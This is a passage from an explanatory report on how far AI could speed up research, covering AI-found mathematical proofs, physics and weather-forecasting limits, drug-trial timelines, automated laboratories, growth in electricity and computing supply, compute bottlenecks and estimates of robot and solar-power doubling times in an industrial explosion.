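Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,099 real research proposals to test similar judgement. They warn that automated researchers that can't reliably reject bad ideas could multiply flawed methods instead of speeding up science. The danger is smaller when experiments quickly expose bad ideas. Baig and colleagues note that some parts of AI safety research are fairly easy to measure, but that others, such as forecasting the risks from future AI systems, have no automatic check.

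Where results are easy to measure, automated researchers could succeed even if they were poor at judging ideas in advance, because they could try many methods and keep those with the best scores. Research proposals have no such scores, so automated research may advance quickly on problems with good measurements while remaining weak at choosing problems. Davidson's plan depends heavily on whether the ability to learn new jobs quickly can be measured well.

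### A direct test of transfer

Researchers could find out by extending the test that Davidson proposes. They would develop, say, 20 learning methods using only coding and mathematics, then stop changing them before trying them elsewhere. Each method would start from the same trained model and get the same examples of unfamiliar work. Some of that work would be digital, such as using new accounting software. The rest would take place outside the computer, such as packing groceries with a robot or negotiating with people who had their own money at stake. Some tasks should take weeks to produce results.

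For each task, the researchers would count how many examples a standard method needed to reach a given level of skill, and how many each new method needed. If a new method cut the number from 10,000 to 100 on digital tasks, its gain would be 100-fold. If it cut the number from 1,000 to 100 for the robot, its gain there would be tenfold. The share of the gain that carried over is

*s* = log(gain on real tasks) / log(gain on digital tasks),

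which here is log 10 / log 100, or one half. Reed's objection would gain support if the methods that ranked highest on digital tasks ranked no better than the others on real ones.

How long it takes to automate a job depends heavily on *s*. Suppose AI now needs 100,000 times as much data as a person, and a new method eliminates that disadvantage on digital tasks. The table shows how much recorded experience the AI would then need to learn a trade that takes a person three years, and how long 1,000 workers would take to record it.

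| Share of the gain that carries over | Data needed, compared with a person | Recorded experience | Time for 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The same | 3 years | 1 day |
| Three quarters | 18 times | 53 years | 3 weeks |
| Half | 316 times | 950 years | 11 months |
| A quarter | 5,600 times | 17,000 years | 17 years |
| None | 100,000 times | 300,000 years | 300 years |

These figures treat watching an expert as equal to practising, which overstates how well the AI would learn. Davidson's estimate of about a year for competitive industries could still hold if half the gain were lost, as long as many people do the job and agree to record it. For a job that only ten people do, the times in the last column would all be a hundred times longer, and losing half the gain would mean 95 years of recording.

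## How far can reasoning replace experiments?

People learning a trade can learn partly from recordings of those who already know it. A researcher, human or artificial, has no such recordings for a discovery that nobody has made, and has to reach it by reasoning from what is already known or by making new observations. Fields differ greatly in how much they need of each.

### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no observations. Its axioms determine which theorems are true, much as the rules of chess determine the best move, so the difficulty is in the computation and ideas needed to find a proof.

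In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid of the right scale gives slightly more. Erdős thought that for any ε > 0, the number could not exceed *n*^(1+ε) once *n* was large enough (Senger 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Will Sawin then showed that some arrangements have at least a constant times *n*^1.014114 pairs. By that formula, doubling the number of pairs per point takes about 2 × 10²¹ times as many points, so nobody could have noticed the effect by drawing examples.

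The model started with a great deal of human mathematics, and the ingredients of the proof had been in print for about sixty years. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that builds the points from an infinite tower of number systems. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the proof in the formal language Lean that assumes only two earlier results, both from the same branch of algebra as the towers.

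The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. It states that every zero of the function, apart from a simple known series, has a real part of exactly one half. If so, the number of primes below any given size stays close to a standard estimate. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros without finding an exception, but no amount of checking could rule one out.

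Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after several independent programs had checked it.

This proof also relied heavily on earlier mathematics. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude, using decades of research, failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the share of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) cites a number theorist's view that the final argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge guided the work for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the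 Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

Opinions differ on how far this ability extends. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the ability may not reach far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's category also includes tests of very different lengths. The Lean community checked 17 million lines in a day, whereas a definite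 test of a drug can take years.

### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists work out what a theory implies, which is close to mathematics, but they also have to ask whether the theory describes nature correctly. AI systems have become extremely good at working out the implications. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and the ability to run programs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. In several cases, the researchers first marked its answer wrong and then found a mistake in the expert's solution.

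One problem asks how a particular black hole exchanges information with its surroundings in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solved the five-dimensional version, and one of its authors took about a day to adapt the calculation to four dimensions. Weaker models copied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra also solved 46 of the 50 problems without web search, although many depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that Astra has memorised much of the literature.

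They call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result, and report that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They think this is because calculation comes late in research, after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned that question into something that can be calculated. In their experience, agents pick uninteresting details when asked for new problems and are poor at switching to an easier problem when the first one proves too hard. They stress that these are impressions, not measurements. Larger pieces of work also cost more. On the end-to-end research tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), Astra at its highest setting ran for an average of 1.7 hours and cost $27.

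Even a flawless calculation cannot establish that the theory behind it is true. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider, which began operating in 2008, to find the heavy partner particles that a theory called supersymmetry predicts. The theory was mathematically consistent and there were good arguments for it, but the collider has found none of these particles. Better calculations could have given physicists a more precise prediction, but they would still have needed an experiment to test it.

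### What Einstein already had

People who think a strong reasoner needs few experiments often point to general relativity. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the wait for the 1919 eclipse held up no real progress, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. It suggests that scientists prefer new observations mainly as a safeguard against hindsight and cheating, and that a careful enough thinker would not need this safeguard.

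The case of Mercury is impressive. The planet's oval orbit slowly rotates, and by 1882 astronomers had found that it turned 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's theory gives the extra rotation in each orbit as

Δφ = 6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)],

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass and *c* is the speed of light. The size of the orbit is *a*, and *e* measures how elongated it is. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no constant to adjust to make the numbers agree.

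The figure of 43 arcseconds, however, was based on records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun that went back to 1677. Einstein also used this old measurement, instead of a new experiment, to test an earlier version of his theory. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's extra rotation from that version's equations and got only 18 arcseconds. He later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning it.

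Einstein's first prediction about starlight was wrong too. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun would bend it by 0.83 arcseconds, about half of his later figure. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned the astronomers. By November 1915 Einstein had corrected the number without the expedition's measurements. So the website is right that better reasoning can make a test unnecessary, but the wait was eight years only if counted from the mistaken prediction of 1911, and three and a half if counted from the finished theory.

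But Urbain Le Verrier, another strong reasoner, had drawn the wrong conclusion from the same data. He discovered the problem with Mercury's orbit in 1859 and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury. He had good reason, since he had correctly predicted Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Astronomers searched for the new planet, which they named Vulcan, for decades without finding it. The two inferences were equally sensible, and only telescope observations could show that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

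General relativity shows how much a reasoner can learn from existing measurements if they happen to bear on the question, as the flickering stars do in "That Alien Message". Einstein took about eight years to develop the theory, and a faster thinker could have taken less time. We can infer little from this example about questions for which nobody has made the relevant measurements.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

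Weather is the best-studied case of a limit on prediction. The equations of air movement are well known, but forecasters never know the exact state of the air at the start, and small errors grow. If errors double every *d* days, a starting error of *e*₀ reaches a size *E*, at which the forecast is useless, after

*T* = *d* log₂(*E*/*e*₀)

days. With a doubling time of two days and a starting error of 1 per cent of *E*, this gives 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would add almost a week. On this formula, forecasts could extend as far as anyone liked, although each extra week would require measurements about eleven times better than before.

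The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the true situation is worse, because errors in small whirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose that an error takes five days to spoil the forecast of the largest weather systems once it has reached the next size down. By a standard theory of turbulence, each halving in size multiplies the time for an error to spread by about 0.63. Forecasters who measured ever smaller whirls would extend their range from 5 days to 8.1, then 10.1, then 11.4, and so on, but never beyond

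5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

The five-day figure is illustrative, but detailed simulations support a limit of this order. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that cutting today's errors in forecasts' starting conditions by 90% would extend useful forecasts of everyday weather by up to five days, to about two weeks.

Machine learning has improved forecasts within that range. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. It beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

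Researchers disagree about whether such models can forecast more than two weeks ahead. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim at the University of Washington tested this in 2025 with GraphCast's forecasts for 2020. They adjusted the starting state of each forecast until the forecast best matched the weather that followed. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. But a real forecaster couldn't make these adjustments, because they depend on knowing the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21 per cent, at four days. Much of the adjustment had evidently cancelled out GraphCast's own mistakes.

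Another experiment gives a reason to distrust long forecasts from such models. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig gave Pangu-Weather pairs of almost identical starting states. In a detailed physical simulation, tiny differences grow very quickly at first, but in Pangu-Weather they grew slowly. The model had never learned the small-scale behaviour behind Lorenz's limit, so it made the weather look more predictable than it is. If GraphCast has the same fault, the 30-day result is partly due to that fault rather than to how predictable the atmosphere is.

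### Biology and medicine

In biology, prediction has already replaced many experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as laboratory methods. It learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over half a century, and DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. A drug's effect on a person is much harder to predict than a protein's shape, however, and no comparable archive of drug effects exists.

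Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered what would hold back a very intelligent AI in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He names five limits:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where more intelligence can't make up for missing measurements;
- complexity, because chaotic systems defeat long-range prediction;
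- constraints from people, such as laws and the rules for clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

He expects these limits to restrict AI heavily at first. He thinks AI will, over time, find ways around all of them except the laws of physics, for example by designing faster experiments.

Dario Amodei forecasts that AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what people would otherwise have achieved in biology in 50 to 100, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. That delay came mainly from a shortage of ideas, and AI could supply more of them.

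New medicines face a different kind of delay. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, published these averages for drugs tested between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Main purpose | Average length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence that it works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Proof in many patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
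| Review | Regulator's decision | 1.3 years | 91% |

The four stages together take 10.5 years, and about 8 per cent of drugs pass all of them. If AI chose drugs well enough to double the success rate in phase 2, twice as many would reach patients, but none would get there sooner. At the past pace, a drug that entered phase 1 on the first day of Amodei's compressed decade would still be under review when the decade ended. His forecast therefore requires shorter trials as well as better drugs.

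Amodei expects better drugs to shorten trials, because many trials are slow only because the drug barely works. A common rule for the number of patients in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 (σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the drug's average benefit and σ is the usual spread between patients. If the benefit is a fifth of the spread, each group needs 400 patients. If the benefit equals the spread, 16 are enough. Small trials are quicker to fill, though the benefit takes as long as before to appear, and safety trials need more people to detect rare side effects.

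The Covid-19 vaccines show how fast a trial can be when almost everything favours speed. The phases of Moderna's trials overlapped, the virus was spreading quickly, and the vaccine's effect was very large. Of the 196 people who fell ill in the main trial of about 30,000, 185 had received the placebo. The first volunteer received a dose in March 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Moderna had settled on the vaccine's design two days after the genome was published, so designing it instantly would have saved only those two days.

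Researchers can also shorten a trial by measuring early signs of benefit, such as lower blood pressure, but these signs sometimes mislead doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since such heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers tested two of these drugs in a trial, the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients taking them died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The doctors' reasoning was plausible, and without the trial they would have kept prescribing the drugs.

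Amodei accepts that some waiting is unavoidable. According to Transformer, people on both sides of the dispute over data mostly agree that experiments that must be done one after another would delay even a fully general AI.

### Automated laboratories

A laboratory can often speed up experiments it can't avoid. If Anyone Builds It cites the Human Genome Project, which was due to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget because researchers kept improving their equipment, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The website adds that a clever experimenter could combine many tests in one, or build a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true.

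In several recent projects, AI has chosen the experiments and robots have carried them out. A team at the University of Illinois used a model trained on natural protein sequences to improve two enzymes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a system called CRESt to look for a cheaper fuel-cell catalyst. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory to lower the cost of making a test protein without living cells.

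| Project | Experiments | Duration | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois enzymes, 2025 | Fewer than 500 variants of each | 4 rounds in 4 weeks | 16 and 26 times the activity |
| MIT catalyst, 2025 | Over 900 recipes, 3,500 tests | 3 months | 9.3 times the power per dollar of palladium |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo, 2026 | Over 36,000 reactions | 6 rounds | 40% lower cost |

The enzyme project shows how much good choices can reduce the number of experiments needed. An enzyme with 250 building blocks has 4,750 variants that differ in one block and about 11 million that differ in two. The team tested fewer than 500 and still found large improvements. GPT-5 instead ran tens of thousands of reactions, because each one was cheap. A good reasoner may still run many experiments, since trying something can be quicker than working out what will happen.

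All three projects had a goal that a machine could measure soon after each experiment. Robots can run more reactions at once and work through the night, but they can't make a mouse age faster. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for a drug against a lung-scarring disease, and reached a candidate in about 18 months. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, so the result needs confirmation in a much larger and longer trial.

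### Where more thought stops helping

Kaj Sotala, then a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, considers this limit in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He starts with human experts, who can learn to predict what will happen next only if some features of the situation predict it and they find out whether they were right. He cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists perform badly. A parole board, for example, never learns what the prisoners it keeps in prison would have done if released, and neither more experience nor greater intelligence would provide that feedback.

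Sotala's evidence that people are still far from the limit comes from a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its participants gave probabilities for events such as a missile launch or a president's fall. The contest scored them by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

2(1 − *p*)²,

where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a coin toss scores 0.5. In the first year the best participants, the "superforecasters", averaged 0.25 and the rest 0.37, equivalent to always giving the right outcome 65 and 57 per cent. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. They had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, and they relied on patient analysis of the possible causes.

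An AI could consider far more causes at once than a person can. Sotala reports that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes, while computer models can include thousands, and he concludes that AI could predict substantially better than people. But the improvement might end at predictions a few years ahead, because Tetlock found that forecasters' accuracy about world politics falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Nobody knows how much of that decline is due to human limitations and how much is because no available evidence could predict the events.

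Sotala also describes an economist who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The economist's prediction was partly wrong because the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had said it would. He could add the government's caution to his next model, but he learned of it by watching what it did.

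### Fewer experiments and none

Good reasoning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. If one of 1,024 explanations is right and a researcher tests them one at a time in random order, finding it takes about 500 tests on average. A researcher who can design each test to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only ten. If each test takes a month, the search shrinks from more than 40 years to ten months. If all ten tests can run at once, it takes one month, but no less, because the researcher still has to wait for one round of results.

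Sometimes a researcher can skip even the last round of experiments. An engineer can use AlphaFold's predicted structure for an ordinary protein without checking it in a laboratory, because earlier experiments have shown how often such predictions are right and AlphaFold gives a confidence score with each one. Those experiments are a less reliable guide to unusual proteins, and they don't show whether a drug aimed at one will help patients. Even if an AI chose the right molecule for the first drug to slow human ageing at the first attempt, only a trial could confirm it, because there would be no earlier successes to compare the prediction with.

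## How fast can electricity supply and computing hardware grow?

Experiments in AI research need chips and electricity. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity, which the IEA puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

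In November 2026 the agency projected roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The yearly growth rate is

(1,000/485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 16 per cent.

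The computation used to train leading language models has grown much faster, fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, it would multiply by 3,125 in five years, while growth of 16 per cent a year would roughly double it.

### How training outgrew the power supply

Most of the growth in training compute came from spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the observed rate.

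The power needed has grown more slowly than the computation. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record power capacity. Computing capacity has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the growth in power, efficiency and duration gives 2.3 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 4.5, which explains most of the fivefold growth.

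The largest site can grow faster than the world's data centres as a whole because it still uses a small share of their electricity. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, less than 2 per cent of what all data centres used in 2025. But if the largest site kept growing 2.3-fold a year and the total grew 16 per cent a year, it would use all the world's data-centre electricity in about six years.

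Longer training runs also help only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company that started later, with better chips and methods, could finish with a better model. It expects leading companies to reach that length around 2027.

Leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's AI chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of working capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, a 20 per cent share becomes about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry's investment would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would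 bring it to $8 trillion, close to 8 per cent of current world output.

### What delays new data centres

Companies can usually build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but the electricity may not be ready when they finish. The IEA identifies delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the manufacturing stage that joins a processor to its memory. More electricity cannot make up for a shortage of packaging or memory. The agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, to last at least until the end of 2027.

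More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are stuck in queues for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term, so some of the delay is administrative.

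Developers in the United States have tried to avoid the queue by generating their own power from natural gas. Satellite images show they have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the sites planned for this. A data centre with its own supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than it uses, because it has no backup from the grid. Gas turbines are also scarce, because orders rose 70 per cent in 2025.

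Better efficiency won't necessarily reduce demand for power. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but reasoning, video and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Epoch AI's latest assessment is that present trends "appear set to continue through 2030". An earlier report, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that companies could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by 2030, and that power was likely to run short before chips. A run of that size would take about 21 million H100s nine months at 40 per cent of full speed. That is roughly as much computing power as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI names investor sentiment, regulation, supply shortages and the automation of research as the most credible reasons the trend might change.

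The IEA's figures suggest that the world's AI computing power will grow more slowly than it does now. Before its November outlook, the agency expected electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If computing power per watt also rose 1.4-fold a year, total AI computing power would grow about sixteenfold in those five years, or 1.7-fold a year, compared with a rough tripling in 2025. A company could still keep to Epoch AI's trend by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run.

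### Data centres in orbit

Data centres in orbit would get almost constant sunlight of about 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at a sunny site on the ground. They wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection, but they could only get rid of heat by radiating it. Even under ideal conditions, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of two-sided radiators at room temperature.

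Computing in orbit is still at the stage of tests and proposals. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip, whereas the largest known data centre on the ground has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027, and SpaceX applied in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

### Why AI researchers would still need chips

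A software intelligence explosion would have to happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips, which AI researchers would share with their experiments. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and runs a million AI researchers, each of which needs one. That leaves half an H100 per researcher for experiments. In a month, half an H100 can do at most about 10²¹ calculations, a hundred-thousandth of the number in a training run of 10²⁶ calculations.

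More careful researchers might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Economists describe how far one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. With research output *Y*, computation *C* and labour *L*, a standard formula is

*Y* = (½*C*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is above one, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below one, output approaches a ceiling. The table shows how output changes as labour grows, with computation fixed at 1.

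| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek adjusted their mix of staff and computation as wages and the price of computation changed between 2014 and 2024.

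When Whitfill and Wu counted all research computation equally, σ was about 2.6. Computation had become cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if the two were good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model the companies could afford. These experiments had become more expensive because leading models grew faster than computation got cheaper, yet companies had not replaced them with labour. This gave a σ of about zero. At that value, extra researchers would add nothing without extra chips.

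Neither estimate is a safe guide to a company with a million AI researchers, because the data cover only four companies, none of which had nearly that much labour per chip. But the disagreement raises the important question of whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

Small experiments can understate the benefits of scale-dependent algorithms, such as the transformer, which save a larger share of computation in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that better algorithms made training about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the amounts of computation leading companies used. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ calculations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

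Later research suggests that even this understates the effect. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, provide a fixed twofold gain. Two other groups estimated gains of 7 and 20 times, and both found that the gain grows with the size of the run.

If future algorithms are like these, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make slower progress than the historical trend suggests. Forethought also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Larger runs may make new kinds of algorithm useful, so an explosion that began after companies had reached runs of 10³² calculations might produce many improvements that nobody could detect at 10²⁷. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how many improvements remain. This argument makes an explosion more plausible after a large expansion of hardware, but it gives no reason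 to expect an explosion without that expansion.

### Robots that build robots

AI could also increase the supply of hardware by building power plants, robots and chip factories. Davidson and Hadshar describe this in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect this industrial growth to start after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly, because a company can copy a trained AI immediately but needs years to make millions of robots.

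At first, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions, better-run firms and more people in manual work could together raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Eventually, very small machines might build almost anything that physics allows.

Two estimates suggest that the number of robots could double in about a year. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half the value of its own buildings and machines. If all those goods were more factories and machines, manufacturing capacity would double in about two years, and working day and night under better management could reduce this to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so would earn back its cost in five months. Including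 the cost of new factories, and subtracting the expense of human planners and engineers, whom AI would replace, brings this to about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper to make as production increased. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on past cost reductions in other industries, that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first took a year, there would be three doublings of a year each, then three of six months, three of three months, and so on. After 18 doublings, which would take less than six years, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and the next doubling would take under a week.

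This calculation assumes that costs fall with the number of robots made, however little time has passed. In the industries that supplied the data, engineers had years between doublings to find faults, redesign products and build new plants. AI could do the design work faster, but some faults appear only after months of use. Davidson and Hadshar support their upper limit by noting that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complex things can reproduce quickly, but not that factories can.

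Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts with government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, replaces human workers with robots and chips, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. He finds that output would double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. The existing economy grows far more slowly, partly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes and partly because extra factories are of little use without workers to run them.

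The first doublings would take longer, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. World demand grew by 3 per cent last year, a rate at which doubling takes about 23 years. On these figures, AI that could do all human work would make electricity supply grow much faster, but power would not suddenly become abundant.

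Binder replies to several objections. If robots could do all but one task in 20, people could move to the rest, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Regulation could delay the process, but he thinks at least one country would allow it for the wealth and military power it would bring. Oil would run short, and switching to solar and nuclear power with present technology would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. Better solar power systems could remove that slowdown.

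### A solar system that doubles in weeks

Binder designed one in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. He starts from the energy payback time, τ, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. A system that reinvests all its energy can grow at a rate of at most 1/τ, so it needs at least

τ ln 2 ≈ 0.69τ

to double. Solar farms today pay back their energy in about a year, largely because their panels contain enough material to last 25 years outdoors. An energy supply that doubled every few weeks would not need panels that last so long, so Binder designs everything to last one year.

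His panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. It has two thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Making a square metre takes 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site the film delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre, so it generates the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

The rest of the system needs more energy than the panels do. Binder adds copper cables, converters to raise the voltage, and 1,000 kilometres of aluminium transmission line. Iron-air batteries store power for the night but return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, so the design also needs extra panels.

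| Part of the system | Energy to build it, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 megajoules | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.572 | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.900 | 10.4 days |

A payback time of 10.4 days allows a doubling every 7.2 days. But factories use most of the energy needed to build the system a couple of days before it delivers any power, which lengthens the doubling time to about 8.7 days.

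Binder then includes the energy needed to build the factories. An ordinary factory spreads this over decades of production, but in an economy that doubles every few weeks, most factories are only weeks old. The faster the growth, the more factory construction adds to the energy cost of each panel. With *g* as the growth rate per day, his equation is

*g*(10.4 + 154*g*) = 1.

The 154 comes from adding up the separate processes, of which aluminium smelting matters most. A smelting cell takes about 16 days to process as much energy, in the form of metal, as went into building it. Solving the equation gives a *g* of 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction and supply delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Binder also tried designs without batteries or long transmission lines, and tried adding up to 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain. In these variations, the shortest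 possible doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

The calculation assumes abundant robot labour, factories close together, and deliveries that arrive exactly when needed. It also allows for decades of engineering progress. The perovskite panels would have to last a year outdoors, and researchers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system and to estimate factory sizes. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

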